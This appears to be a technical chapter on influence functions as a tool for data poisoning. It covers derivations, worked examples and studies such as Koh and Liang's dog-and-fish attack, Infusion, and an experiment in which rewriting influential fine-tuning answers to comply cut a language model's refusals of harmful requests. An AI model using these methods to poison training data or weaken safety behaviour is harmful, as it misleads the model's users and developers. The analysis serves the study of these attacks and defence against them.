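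Louis Jaeckel had described a related idea, the infinitesimal jackknife, in a 1972 Bell Labs memorandum. The ordinary jackknife leaves out each data point in turn and refits the model. Jaeckel's version changes the point's weight by a tiny amount, so the statistician can find the effect by differentiation instead of refitting. According to *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018), statisticians have mostly used it to prove theoretical results about large samples. The standard reference for the formula is Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). Their data sets were tiny by modern standards, and one of their papers from 1980 used 24 observations and ten parameters.

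Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with thousands of parameters, mainly to explain predictions by tracing them to the training examples responsible. An attacker can use the same calculation to decide which examples to alter and how.

### The effect of extra weight

Suppose the learner minimises the average loss $R(\theta) = \frac1n \sum_i \ell(z_i, \theta)$, where each example's loss includes a share of the regulariser. Assume that $R$ is twice differentiable and strictly convex. If one training example $z$ gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$, the new parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimise $R(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z, \theta)$, and the gradient is zero there:

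$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Let $\Delta$ be the change in the parameters. Since $\nabla R$ was zero before the change, the first term is now approximately $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $R$. The second is approximately $\epsilon\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z, \hat\theta)$, because correcting it for the move would only add a product of two small quantities. Solving for $\Delta$ and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the influence of $z$ on the parameters:

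$$\mathcal I(z) = \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

Each example has weight $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$ and changes the parameters by about $-\mathcal I(z)/n$.

A simple example shows how good the approximation is. Suppose ten numbers have a mean of 5 and one of them is 14. With the loss $(x - \theta)^2$, the gradient for this number is $2(5-14) = -18$ and the Hessian is 2, so its influence is 9. The formula predicts that removing the number will lower the mean by 0.9, to 4.1. The true mean of the other nine is 4. With a thousand numbers and the same mean, the predicted fall is 0.009 and the actual fall is 0.009009.

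The error therefore shrinks faster than the effect. Giordano and colleagues prove a general version of this for smooth learners whose Hessian stays safely invertible. If no example has an extremely large gradient, the error in estimating the effect of leaving out a fixed number of points shrinks as $1/n^2$, while the effect shrinks only as $1/n$. This result is reassuring for ordinary data, but a poisoner may well choose a point with an extremely large gradient.

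An attacker usually cares about a prediction, not about the parameters. By the chain rule, extra weight on $z$ changes the loss on a test example $z_{\text{test}}$ at the rate

$$\mathcal I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

If this number is positive, the training example harms the prediction, and removing it should lower the test loss. If the number is negative, the example helps.

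### What makes a point influential

For logistic regression, let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct label of the training example, and $p_{\text{test}}$ the same for the test example. The influence is then

$$\mathcal I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\,y_{\text{test}}\,y\,(1 - p_{\text{test}})(1 - p)\; x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x .$$

The factor $1-p$ gives more influence to training examples that the model fits badly. An example with $p = 0.5$ has fifty times the influence of one with the same features and $p = 0.99$. Outliers and ambiguous examples can therefore dominate the parameters.

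The inverse Hessian gives more influence to examples that differ from the rest in a direction where the data vary little. Suppose one word occurs in half of all emails and another in one email in 200. If the model is about equally confident in both groups, and we ignore the regulariser and correlations with other words, the curvature for the rare word's weight is a hundred times smaller than for the common word's, because a hundred times fewer emails contain the rare word. An email containing the rare word then has a hundred times as much influence on that word's weight as an equally badly fitted email containing the common word has on the common word's weight.

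Koh and Liang checked that the factor $1-p$ and the Hessian both matter, using a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without $1-p$, the formula overestimated the influence of many training images that the model already fitted well. Without the Hessian, it rated every training 7 as helpful for recognising a test 7 and every training 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so neither is the inner product of two images. But many of the harmful images were 7s. A 7 written in an unusual way can lead the model to associate the wrong pixels with the label, which makes it less likely to recognise a more ordinary 7.

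A training point's influence also depends on the model. In a comparison of two classifiers that separated photographs of dogs and fish, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel behaved like a soft nearest-neighbour rule. When the test image was a fish, training fish that resembled it pixel by pixel were mostly helpful, similar-looking dogs were mostly harmful, and images far from it in pixel distance had almost no influence. For a classifier built on a neural network's features, pixel distance mattered much less, and some of the most helpful images for recognising a fish were dogs.

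### Altering a point

To replace a training example $z$ with an altered version $z'$, imagine moving weight gradually from one to the other. The learner then minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z',\theta) - \epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$, and the replacement is complete at $\epsilon = 1/n$. The two influences combine to give

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} - \hat\theta \;\approx\; \frac1n\big(\mathcal I(z') - \mathcal I(z)\big) = -\frac1n\,H^{-1}\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(z', \hat\theta) - \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \hat\theta)\big).$$

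(Koh and Liang print the middle expression with a minus sign. This must be a slip, because their next approximation has the correct sign.)

If the alteration adds a small vector $\delta$ to the features, the difference between the two gradients is approximately $[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \hat\theta)]\,\delta$. The test loss then changes by $g^\top \delta$, where

$$g^\top = -\frac1n\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_x \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

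An attacker who wants to raise the test loss moves the features in the direction of $g$.

This is the gradient that Mei and Zhu obtained by implicit differentiation. Their $F$ was the gradient of the learner's objective, and the features of example $i$ appear only in that example's term, so $\partial F/\partial x_i$ equals $\frac1n \nabla_x \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i, \hat\theta)$. Substituting this into $-H^{-1}\,\partial F/\partial x_i$ gives the formula above when the attacker wants to change the test loss. Koh and Liang acknowledge that for continuous data their attack is mathematically equivalent to the earlier attacks on support vector machines, regression, topic models and recommenders, which were derived from the KKT conditions.

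The influence formula also covers changes that cannot be small, such as replacing a word or flipping a label, because it requires only the weight $1/n$ to be small, not the distance between $z$ and $z'$. It can also be more accurate than the derivative for a continuous change. In the earlier two-point example, retraining gave a rise of 0.0060. The derivative predicted 0.0078, while this formula predicts 0.0062 because it evaluates the gradient at the altered point instead of extrapolating from the original.

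For a flipped label in logistic regression, the difference between the two gradients simplifies to $yx$, so

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} - \hat\theta \approx -\frac1n\,H^{-1}\,y\,x .$$

The factor $1-p$ has disappeared. Removing the same example would move the parameters in the same direction but only $1-p$ times as far. If the model gives an example's label a probability of 95%, flipping that label has about twenty times the effect of deleting the example. This agrees with Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's attack on the labels of a support vector machine, in which the points worth flipping often had no influence beforehand.

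### Ranking the training set

Influence functions rank the existing training points by how much they are worth altering. The gradient methods of 2012 and 2015 show how to improve a poisoned point but don't provide this ranking. In the formula for $\mathcal I(z, z_{\text{test}})$, the vector $s_{\text{test}} = H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)$ is the same for every training example, so the attacker can compute it once. The influence of each example is then minus the inner product of $s_{\text{test}}$ with that example's gradient.

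Koh and Liang demonstrated the ranking on a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital within 30 days, using data on 20,000 patients with 127 features each. Of the 24 children under ten in the training set, only three had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, which left four children, three of whom had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its weights did not reveal the cause, because 14 features had larger weights than the one that marks a patient as a child. But for a misclassified child picked at random, the four children left in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. A defender can use a similar ranking to look for mislabelled examples.

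They did not test the formula for discrete changes. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, using four language models of one to seven billion parameters. They used influence scores to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, then altered 2.5% of the fine-tuning data. Replacing the answers in the chosen examples with refusals made the models decline more often, and substituting direct answers made them decline less often. Both effects were much larger than those of rewriting randomly chosen examples. However, deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, although the scores are meant to predict the effects of such changes. The scores were thus useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though they did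 not reliably predict the effects of deleting or reweighting them. The study did not test the replacement formula itself, because it ranked the examples by the influence of their original answers.

### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

For a model with $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples, computing the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2$ operations, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ more. But as in Mei and Zhu's attack, the formula requires only the product of the inverse and a vector, which can be computed without forming the matrix.

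They rely on a method that Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes when the parameters move in the direction $v$:

$$Hv = \frac{d}{dr}\,\nabla R(\hat\theta + r v)\bigg|_{r=0}.$$

Software that computes gradients automatically can also compute this derivative, with about as much computation as a gradient needs. One Hessian-vector product over the whole training set takes on the order of $np$ operations.

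The *conjugate gradient* method turns the inversion into an optimisation problem. It minimises $\frac12 t^\top H t - v^\top t$, whose gradient $Ht - v$ is zero at $t = H^{-1}v$. Each step needs one Hessian-vector product, which requires a pass through all the training data. In exact arithmetic the method finds the answer after at most $p$ steps, and in practice far fewer often give a good approximation.

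The *stochastic* method, which Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan published in 2016 under the name LiSSA, samples the data instead. It uses the matrix version of a familiar series. For a number $h$ between 0 and 1,

$$\frac1h = 1 + (1-h) + (1-h)^2 + \dots$$

With $h = 0.5$, the partial sums are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. For the Hessian, the same idea gives a simple procedure:

1. Scale the loss so that no example's curvature exceeds 1, and start with $u_0 = v$.
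2. Pick a training example $z_s$ at random and compute $u_j = v + u_{j-1} - \nabla^2_\theta \ell(z_s, \hat\theta)\,u_{j-1}$.
3. Repeat step 2 until the result settles down.
4. Run the whole procedure several times and average the results.

The Hessian of a single random example is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the full Hessian. Each step draws its example independently, so the noise averages out over many runs. With $r$ runs of $t$ steps, finding $s_{\text{test}}$ and then the influence of every training example takes on the order of $np + rtp$ operations. For a digit classifier with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images, Koh and Liang used ten runs of 5,000 steps. Ignoring constant factors, this takes several thousand times fewer operations than building and inverting the Hessian.

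The number of steps LiSSA needs depends on how flat the loss is in its flattest directions. If the curvature in some direction is 0.001 after scaling, the series needs about 4,600 terms to come within 1% of the right answer. Training points have the most influence in these flat directions, so stopping early underestimates the effects that matter most to an attacker. In practice, LiSSA often needs thousands of iterations for accurate results, according to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025).

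*Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) shows that a single run of LiSSA is identical to stochastic gradient descent on the quadratic function that conjugate gradients minimise, so it is just as sensitive to noise and step size. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) proves that LiSSA may not converge if each step samples too few examples, and explains how to choose its settings from two summary measures of the curvature.

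Altering a point takes one more derivative. The attacker computes $s_{\text{test}}$, takes its inner product with the training example's gradient, and differentiates this single number with respect to the example's features, which avoids storing the large matrix $\nabla_x \nabla_\theta \ell$.

### Checks against retraining

Koh and Liang tested the estimates by removing training examples one at a time and retraining, first with logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits. For one misclassified test image, they found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and compared the predicted change in the test image's loss with the actual change. The predicted and actual changes matched closely with both conjugate gradients and the stochastic method. A single stochastic run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

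Their second model, a convolutional network, broke the assumptions because its loss is not convex and it had not converged after 500,000 training steps. The loss had negative curvature in some directions, so they added a damping term of 0.01 to every direction to make the Hessian invertible. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 for the 100 most influential images.

The estimates can still be useful when training stops before the gradient of $R$ reaches zero, because the influence formula captures the part of a further Newton step that differs between training examples. The rest of the step would move the parameters even if no example got extra weight, and it is approximately the same whichever example does.

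The test was still mild, because the network had only 2,616 parameters and trained on a tenth of MNIST. Each retraining run continued from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps, so the test left out the differences that arise when a network restarts from new random values. Correlation also measures only whether the predictions rise and fall with the true changes, so a method that overestimated every change threefold could still score 0.86.

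### Smoothing the hinge

The hinge loss of a linear support vector machine consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. When the derivatives at the kink were set to zero for a model that separated 1s from 7s, the influence formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing support vectors.

A small example shows why. A support vector machine trained on a positive point at 1 and a negative point at −1, with $C = 1$ and no bias, learns the weight $w = 1$, where neither point has any hinge loss. Removing either point leaves $w$ at 1, because the other is enough to keep it there. But if the training software stops with both points slightly inside the margin, the formula includes the full slope of the removed point's hinge loss and only the regulariser's curvature, so it predicts that $w$ will fall from 1 to 0.

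Koh and Liang kept the trained weights but replaced the hinge with a smooth curve when calculating influence:

$$\text{SmoothHinge}(s, t) = t\,\log\!\big(1 + e^{(1-s)/t}\big), \qquad s = y\,w^\top x .$$

As $t$ approaches zero, this curve approaches the hinge. With $t = 0.001$, the predicted changes had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes for the 100 most influential images, and with $t = 0.1$ the correlation was 0.91. In the small example, the smoothed loss with $t = 0.001$ has a curvature of 250 at each point, and the predicted fall in $w$ is only 0.001.

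For support vector machines, the influence calculation agrees with the 2012 gradient only when the hinge is smoothed and $t$ is small. For a point inside the margin, the raw hinge gives the simple formula that Mei and Zhu printed for their wine classifier. This formula omits the margin support vectors' response, which the 2012 gradient includes. Smoothing restores most of this response because, as $t$ shrinks, the curvature at the margin support vectors grows without limit and holds them on the edge of the margin.

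### Dogs, fish and invisible changes

Koh and Liang attacked a classifier trained on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. They used Inception v3, an image-recognition network, and froze all its layers except the top one. The frozen layers turned each photograph into a fixed list of features, and training fitted only the top layer to them. The learner was therefore logistic regression, with a convex objective and a well-defined solution. It classified 591 of 600 test images correctly.

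The attack took each of these 591 images as a separate target. It started from a real training image and repeated three operations 100 times. Each time, it computed the gradient $g$ and moved every pixel by 0.02 in the direction of the sign of $g$, replaced the result with the nearest image that rounds to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original, and retrained the top layer. The training images kept their correct labels throughout.

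| Training images altered | Share of the training set | Targets misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 335 of 591 (57%) |
| 2 | 0.11% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.56% | 590 of 591 |

Each target had its own poisoned training set, so the 57% is the share of the 591 targets flipped by separate attacks, not the share of all images that one altered photograph caused the classifier to get wrong. Koh and Liang also tried a shared attack on 30 photographs of Koh's dog, and changing a single training image flipped the classifier's predictions for 16 of them. But photographs of one dog are much more alike than the 591 targets.

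The altered images look the same as the originals, unlike the blurred digits in the 2012 attack. They also round to the same 8-bit values, so saving them as ordinary 8-bit image files would erase the changes. The attacker therefore has to insert unrounded numbers into the training data, which someone who can only upload photographs cannot do.

Such tiny changes work because the frozen network amplifies them. An altered image moved less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but about the full average distance when measured in the features that the top layer received. A defender might therefore notice the attack in the features even though it is invisible in the photographs.

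Koh and Liang observed that the attack pushed training images in directions where the data varied little, which made the top layer overfit in those directions. They expected the attack to become harder with more training data. Ambiguous training images were especially useful to the attack. Altering one that contained both a dog and a fish flipped the model's predictions for 16 photographs of the dog. The model gave that image's label a probability of only 77%, lower than for any other training image.

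### Training the features as well

In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) applied the same perturbation formula, with an approximate Hessian, to networks that learn their own features. They trained a small residual network on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. For each of 200 test images and each of the ten classes, they used influence scores to choose 100 training images, about 0.2% of the data, and altered them to make the network assign the test image to that class. The probability of the chosen class rose in all 2,000 experiments, and the share in which it was the network's top prediction rose from 10% to 37%.

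The 10% results from the setup, since one of the ten classes is always the network's original prediction. If those 200 cases stayed as they were, the attack changed the prediction in about 30% of the other 1,800. Random noise of the same size had much less effect. Replacing the most influential training image with a mislabelled copy of the test image was also less effective than the attack, although inserting 100 such copies usually worked at least as well.

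This is a harder setting than the dogs and fish, but the retraining was short. The network trained on clean data for nine passes, and the altered images appeared only in the tenth. The effect weakened when Rosser and colleagues retrained for longer. In a language model with eight million parameters, altering 100 children's stories shifted the probabilities of the chosen words in the intended direction but changed the top-ranked word in only about 0.1% of the positions tested.

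## When do influence estimates mislead?

Suppose a learner fits $y = \theta x$ by least squares to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 2). The solution is $\hat\theta = \sum x_i y_i / \sum x_i^2 = 11/14$, or about 0.786. Without the third point, $\theta = 1$ fits the other two perfectly, so removing it raises $\theta$ by 0.214. The influence formula predicts a rise of only 0.077.

The error comes from the curvature. The formula divides by $\sum x_i^2 = 14$, which is the curvature of the full data set up to a constant factor, but 9 of those 14 units come from the third point and vanish with it. If $r_i = y_i - \hat\theta x_i$ is the residual of point $i$, then removing the point changes $\theta$ as follows:

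$$\text{estimated change} = -\frac{x_i r_i}{\sum_j x_j^2}, \qquad \text{true change} = \frac{\text{estimated change}}{1 - h_i}, \qquad h_i = \frac{x_i^2}{\sum_j x_j^2}.$$

Statisticians call $h_i$ the leverage of the point. If $y_i$ rises by one, the model's prediction at $x_i$ rises by $h_i$. The third point has a leverage of 9/14, so the missing factor is $1/(1 - 9/14) = 2.8$.

| Point | Leverage | Estimated change on removal | True change |
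|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.07 | −0.015 | −0.016 |
| (2, 2) | 0.29 | −0.061 | −0.086 |
| (3, 2) | 0.64 | +0.077 | +0.214 |

The third point matters two and a half times as much as the second, but only 25% more according to the estimate. Although the third point lies a full unit below the line through the other two, it pulls the fitted line towards itself, which leaves a residual of only −0.36.

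With several features, the leverage is $h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$, where the rows of $X$ are the training examples. Without a regulariser, the leverages add up to the number of parameters. A model with ten parameters and 10,000 examples therefore has an average leverage of 0.001, and the error is negligible for a typical point. But influential points tend to have unusual features and therefore high leverage, so the estimate tends to be worst for the points most useful to an attacker.

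Leverage is also high when a model has about as many parameters as examples. The dog-and-fish classifier had 2,048 features and 1,800 training images, so only the regulariser kept the leverages below 1.

### Adding and relabelling points

For an added point, the error goes the other way. If an attacker adds (3, 2) to the points (1, 1) and (2, 2), which give $\theta = 1$, the formula predicts a fall of 0.6. The true fall is 0.214, so the estimate is too large by the same factor of 2.8. If the attacker adds (10, 0) instead, the formula predicts that $\theta$ will fall to −19. It actually falls to 0.048, because the new point adds curvature that limits how far $\theta$ moves. An attacker who trusted the estimate would keep moving the point farther out, expecting unlimited damage, but no point with $y = 0$ can push $\theta$ below zero.

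The influence estimate is exact for a label change in least squares, because the curvature depends only on the features. If the attacker changes the third label from 2 to 3, both the formula and retraining give a rise of 3/14. The estimate is not exact for logistic regression, where the curvature also depends on the model's predicted probabilities. Attacks that take small steps and retrain after each one, like the dog-and-fish attack, limit the error for any learner.

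### Groups of points

An attacker usually controls more than one point. The standard estimate for a group is the sum of its members' estimates, which can be much less accurate than the individual estimates. Suppose ten identical points each have a leverage of $h = 0.09$. The actual effect of removing $k$ of them is $1/(1 - kh)$ times the predicted effect, which is about 1.1 times for one point and ten times for all ten.

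Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, proved a version of this formula for logistic regression and similar models, with a single Newton step in place of full retraining. To try to make the estimates fail on real data, they trained logistic regression models on five data sets and removed 1,700 groups from each, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training points. Some groups shared a feature value or formed a cluster, and others contained the points with the largest influence on a test example.

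The estimates were often far too small, but they ranked the groups well, with a rank correlation between predicted and actual effects of 0.89 to 0.99. The main exception to the underestimation was groups whose removal lowered the test loss. The Newton step, which recomputes the Hessian without the group, was much more accurate on most of the data sets. In the three-point example, it divides by 5 instead of 14 and gives the exact answer. However, it requires more computation because each group needs its own inverse Hessian.

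Koh and colleagues could not explain why the rankings were so good. Their theory allows much worse ones, and they constructed artificial data on which the influence estimate and the Newton step have opposite signs. Because a poisoner chooses points deliberately, good rankings on ordinary data offer limited reassurance. Koh and colleagues also studied a more natural kind of group, the sentences each crowdworker contributed to a language data set, which is close to what a malicious contributor would control. The rank correlation for these groups was somewhat lower, at 0.77 to 0.86.

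The estimate tends to be too large for added groups, as it is for single points. An attacker who used it to decide how many points to add would therefore tend to add too few.

### Deep networks

The neural network in the original 2017 check had only about 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) repeated the check on larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. For a given test image, they took the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence, removed them one at a time, and retrained from the existing parameters for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives the rank correlations between estimated and actual effects for the test image with the highest loss, with the networks listed roughly from shallow to deep. In deep learning, a penalty on the squared weights is usually called weight decay.

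| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, the estimates were worse for deeper networks and for networks trained without weight decay. The CIFAR-10 results were less consistent, and the estimates for three of the networks were better without weight decay. Each figure comes from one test image and 40 training images, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily be chance. For the small CNN, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

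One possible cause is the approximate inversion of the Hessian. To test this, Basu and colleagues also used a tiny network on the Iris flower measurements, where they could invert the Hessian exactly. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The formula itself was therefore failing, and adding parameters made it worse, as expected from leverage.

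At the scale of ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. But retraining was hardly a reliable standard there either. Training the original model for two more passes, without removing any images, lowered the loss on one test image by 0.68. The effect of removing a single image would be hard to detect among changes of that size.

The formula can also mislead in directions where the loss is very flat. If the gradient has a component of 0.01 in a direction where the curvature is 0.001, the formula predicts a move of 10, far beyond the region where a linear approximation makes sense. Adding damping of 0.01 reduces the predicted move to 0.9, but the prediction then depends mostly on the damping. *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (Lyu, Jang and colleagues, 2023) avoids many of these directions by estimating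 changes only in the parameters most relevant to the altered data. When this method was used to make image and text classifiers forget a class of examples, updating 10% of the parameters preserved up to 2.1 percentage points more accuracy than methods based on the ordinary formula.

### A substitute for retraining

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argued that much of this apparent failure comes from comparing the estimates with the wrong thing. They divided the gap between an influence estimate and full retraining into five parts:

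1. Full retraining starts from new random parameters, whereas the formula describes a small move from the existing ones.
2. Damping penalises any move away from the existing parameters, and retraining has no such penalty.
3. Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so further training changes them even if the data stay the same.
4. The formula is linear and the true response is curved.
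5. The software solves the linear system only approximately.

Across tasks from regression to language modelling, the first three parts accounted for most of the gap. For most of the networks, the last two were at least ten times smaller. (On the first part the evidence conflicts somewhat. Basu and colleagues had obtained similar correlations whether they retrained from scratch or from the existing parameters.)

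Bae and colleagues then defined a quantity that the estimates do approximate well, the *proximal Bregman response function*. It gives the parameters that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_i D_i\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, f_{\hat\theta}(x_i)\big) + \epsilon\,\ell(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \hat\theta\|^2 ,$$

where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output for example $i$ and $\hat\theta$ are the parameters at the end of training. The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far an output has moved from its current value. For squared error, it is just the squared difference between the two outputs. With $\epsilon = -1/n$, which corresponds to removing $z$, the response function describes a model that does worse on $z$ while its other outputs and its parameters change as little as possible. With $\epsilon = 0$, the minimum is at $\hat\theta$ even if training stopped early, so the third part of the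 gap disappears.

The matching influence formula replaces the Hessian with the *Gauss-Newton* matrix, which includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs but omits the curvature of the network. For the usual losses this matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive damping makes it invertible. The formula then gives the exact rate at which the response function changes at $\epsilon = 0$.

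This doesn't remove the leverage error. In the three-point example with $\lambda = 0$, the response function gives a rise of exactly 0.214, the same as retraining, while the influence estimate is still 0.077. The discrepancy belongs to the fourth part of the gap, which is small only when no removed point or group has much leverage. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) address this error for groups in *Groups Don't Move as One*. They point out that a group's estimate may be near zero because its members have little effect or because large effects cancel. Their method sorts the members into clusters, restores the group's missing curvature, and adjusts how much each cluster contributes. The adjusted estimates predicted the response function better than the plain sums. The experiments used the response function as the standard, so they don't show whether the adjusted estimates also predict retraining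 better.

Bae and colleagues list poisoning among the uses for which the response function can replace retraining. This substitution is reasonable for explaining an existing model, but an attacker needs to predict what the victim's training run will produce. If the victim starts from random parameters, the first three parts of the gap are errors in that prediction. They matter less if the victim briefly fine-tunes a public model that the attacker also has.

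Even then, the forecast has a limited life. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, compared two training runs that differ only in the weight $\epsilon$ of one example. If $\delta_t$ is the difference between their parameters after $t$ steps of size $\eta$, then approximately

$$\delta_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t - \eta\,\epsilon\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta_t).$$

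The difference shrinks in directions of positive curvature and grows in directions of negative curvature. A residual network in the experiments had curvature as low as −5. With a step size of 0.01, the difference in that direction would grow by 5% per step, or about 130-fold in 100 steps if the curvature stayed the same. Influence estimates for this network and for BERT, a language model, predicted the effect of reweighting for only a limited number of steps, even with all randomness removed from training. A few training steps on influential examples still corrected many of the models' mistakes.

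### EK-FAC

Inverting the Gauss-Newton matrix directly takes too much computation for large networks. The most common approximation is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Gauss-Newton matrix has a trillion entries. EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers and builds its approximation for each layer from two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together.

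The eigenvectors of these two matrices combine into a million directions in the space of weights. EK-FAC measures the curvature along each direction from the training data and ignores interactions between directions. To multiply a gradient by the inverse, it splits the gradient into components along these directions, divides each component by the curvature along that direction plus the damping, and converts the result back.

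*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC for language models and checked the estimates against the response function rather than against the results of retraining. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) compared methods on a language model with about 1.6 million parameters and found that EK-FAC offered the best balance of accuracy and computation. A method based on the Hessian's largest eigenvalues took about 120 times as much computation for each pair of examples and gave poor estimates. On poisoned data, however, *Delta-Influence* reports that EK-FAC often fails to trace a model's abnormal behaviour to the examples that caused it.

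### How far Infusion gets

The *Infusion* attack is a direct test of whether EK-FAC estimates are good enough for poisoning. It made a small network give the attacker's chosen class 37% of the time instead of 10%. Rosser and colleagues found that altering images chosen by influence had a much stronger effect than altering random images, so the estimates were useful for deciding where to intervene, as they were for the groups in logistic regression.

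The latest version of the paper, from March 2026, describes the altered images as "visually imperceptible", but the stated limit on the changes doesn't guarantee this. The limit is 1.0, apparently for each pixel value. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that would allow the attacker to replace an image with any other. The step size is more restrictive, because fifty steps of 0.001 can move a pixel by at most 0.05 if each step has a fixed size. That is about 13 of the 255 brightness levels on the 0-to-1 scale, or about three if the images were first rescaled to unit variance, as is common. Changes this small are hard to see in a small photograph, so the description is plausible for these experiments. They could also survive saving as an ordinary image file, unlike the changes in the dog-and-fish attack.

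The short retraining is a more serious limitation, because the effect fades when the network trains on the altered images for more than one pass. We would expect this from the work on diverging training runs. The main result applies to a network that is almost fully trained when the altered images are added.

In 300 further experiments, Rosser and colleagues used one type of image network to compute the changes to the training data, then trained another type on the changed data. The attack sometimes carried over, more often from a plain convolutional network to a residual network than the other way round.

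The attack was much less effective on text. In one experiment, a small transformer had learned to encrypt messages by shifting each letter a given number of places. Altering 100 of the 30,000 training examples made the wrong shift more likely, but the model remained confident in the right one. (The paper gives this share as 0.03%, but it is 0.33%.) The attack also changed the vectors representing the characters, which an attacker who can only supply text couldn't do. With a 26-letter alphabet, the attack worked better for shifts that share a factor with 26, apparently because it exploited patterns the model already used for modular arithmetic.

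For a language model trained on children's stories, the attacker had to change actual words, about 19 word fragments in each altered story. One story was meant to make the model write "cat" where it would normally write "bee", but the optimisation removed mentions of cats and added "bee" and "hive", which is hard to reconcile with that goal. Rosser and colleagues call their language results "pretty weak", and they regard the method as bringing out tendencies a model already has rather than installing new ones.

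### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

Luo and colleagues' September 2026 study also compared how deleting, reweighting and rewriting training examples affected refusals of harmful requests. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model and ranked the training examples by their estimated influence on refusals. "Helpful" examples are predicted to encourage refusals, and "harmful" ones to discourage them. The table gives scores on HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. The model fine-tuned on the unaltered data scored 0.841.

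| Change to the selected examples | Helpful | Harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite the answers to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the answers to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the helpful examples lowered the score, and doubling the weight of the harmful ones raised it, the opposite of what the estimates predict. Deleting either group had the same small effect. In the experiments on unanswerable questions, other weights produced no consistent pattern either.

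Rewriting the answers to comply did far more damage, especially when the selected examples were helpful. On another test of harmful requests, however, choosing examples by influence had little advantage over choosing them at random. Rewriting the helpful examples lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334, and rewriting random ones lowered it to 0.346.

### Randomness between training runs

Luo and colleagues trained on the data in the same order in every run. An attacker usually can't control this order, and it can change the influence estimates. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the first two images of one class between runs. An image's influence score was high when it came first and much lower when it came second. Across many random seeds, influence functions and two other popular methods selected inconsistent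 sets of influential examples.

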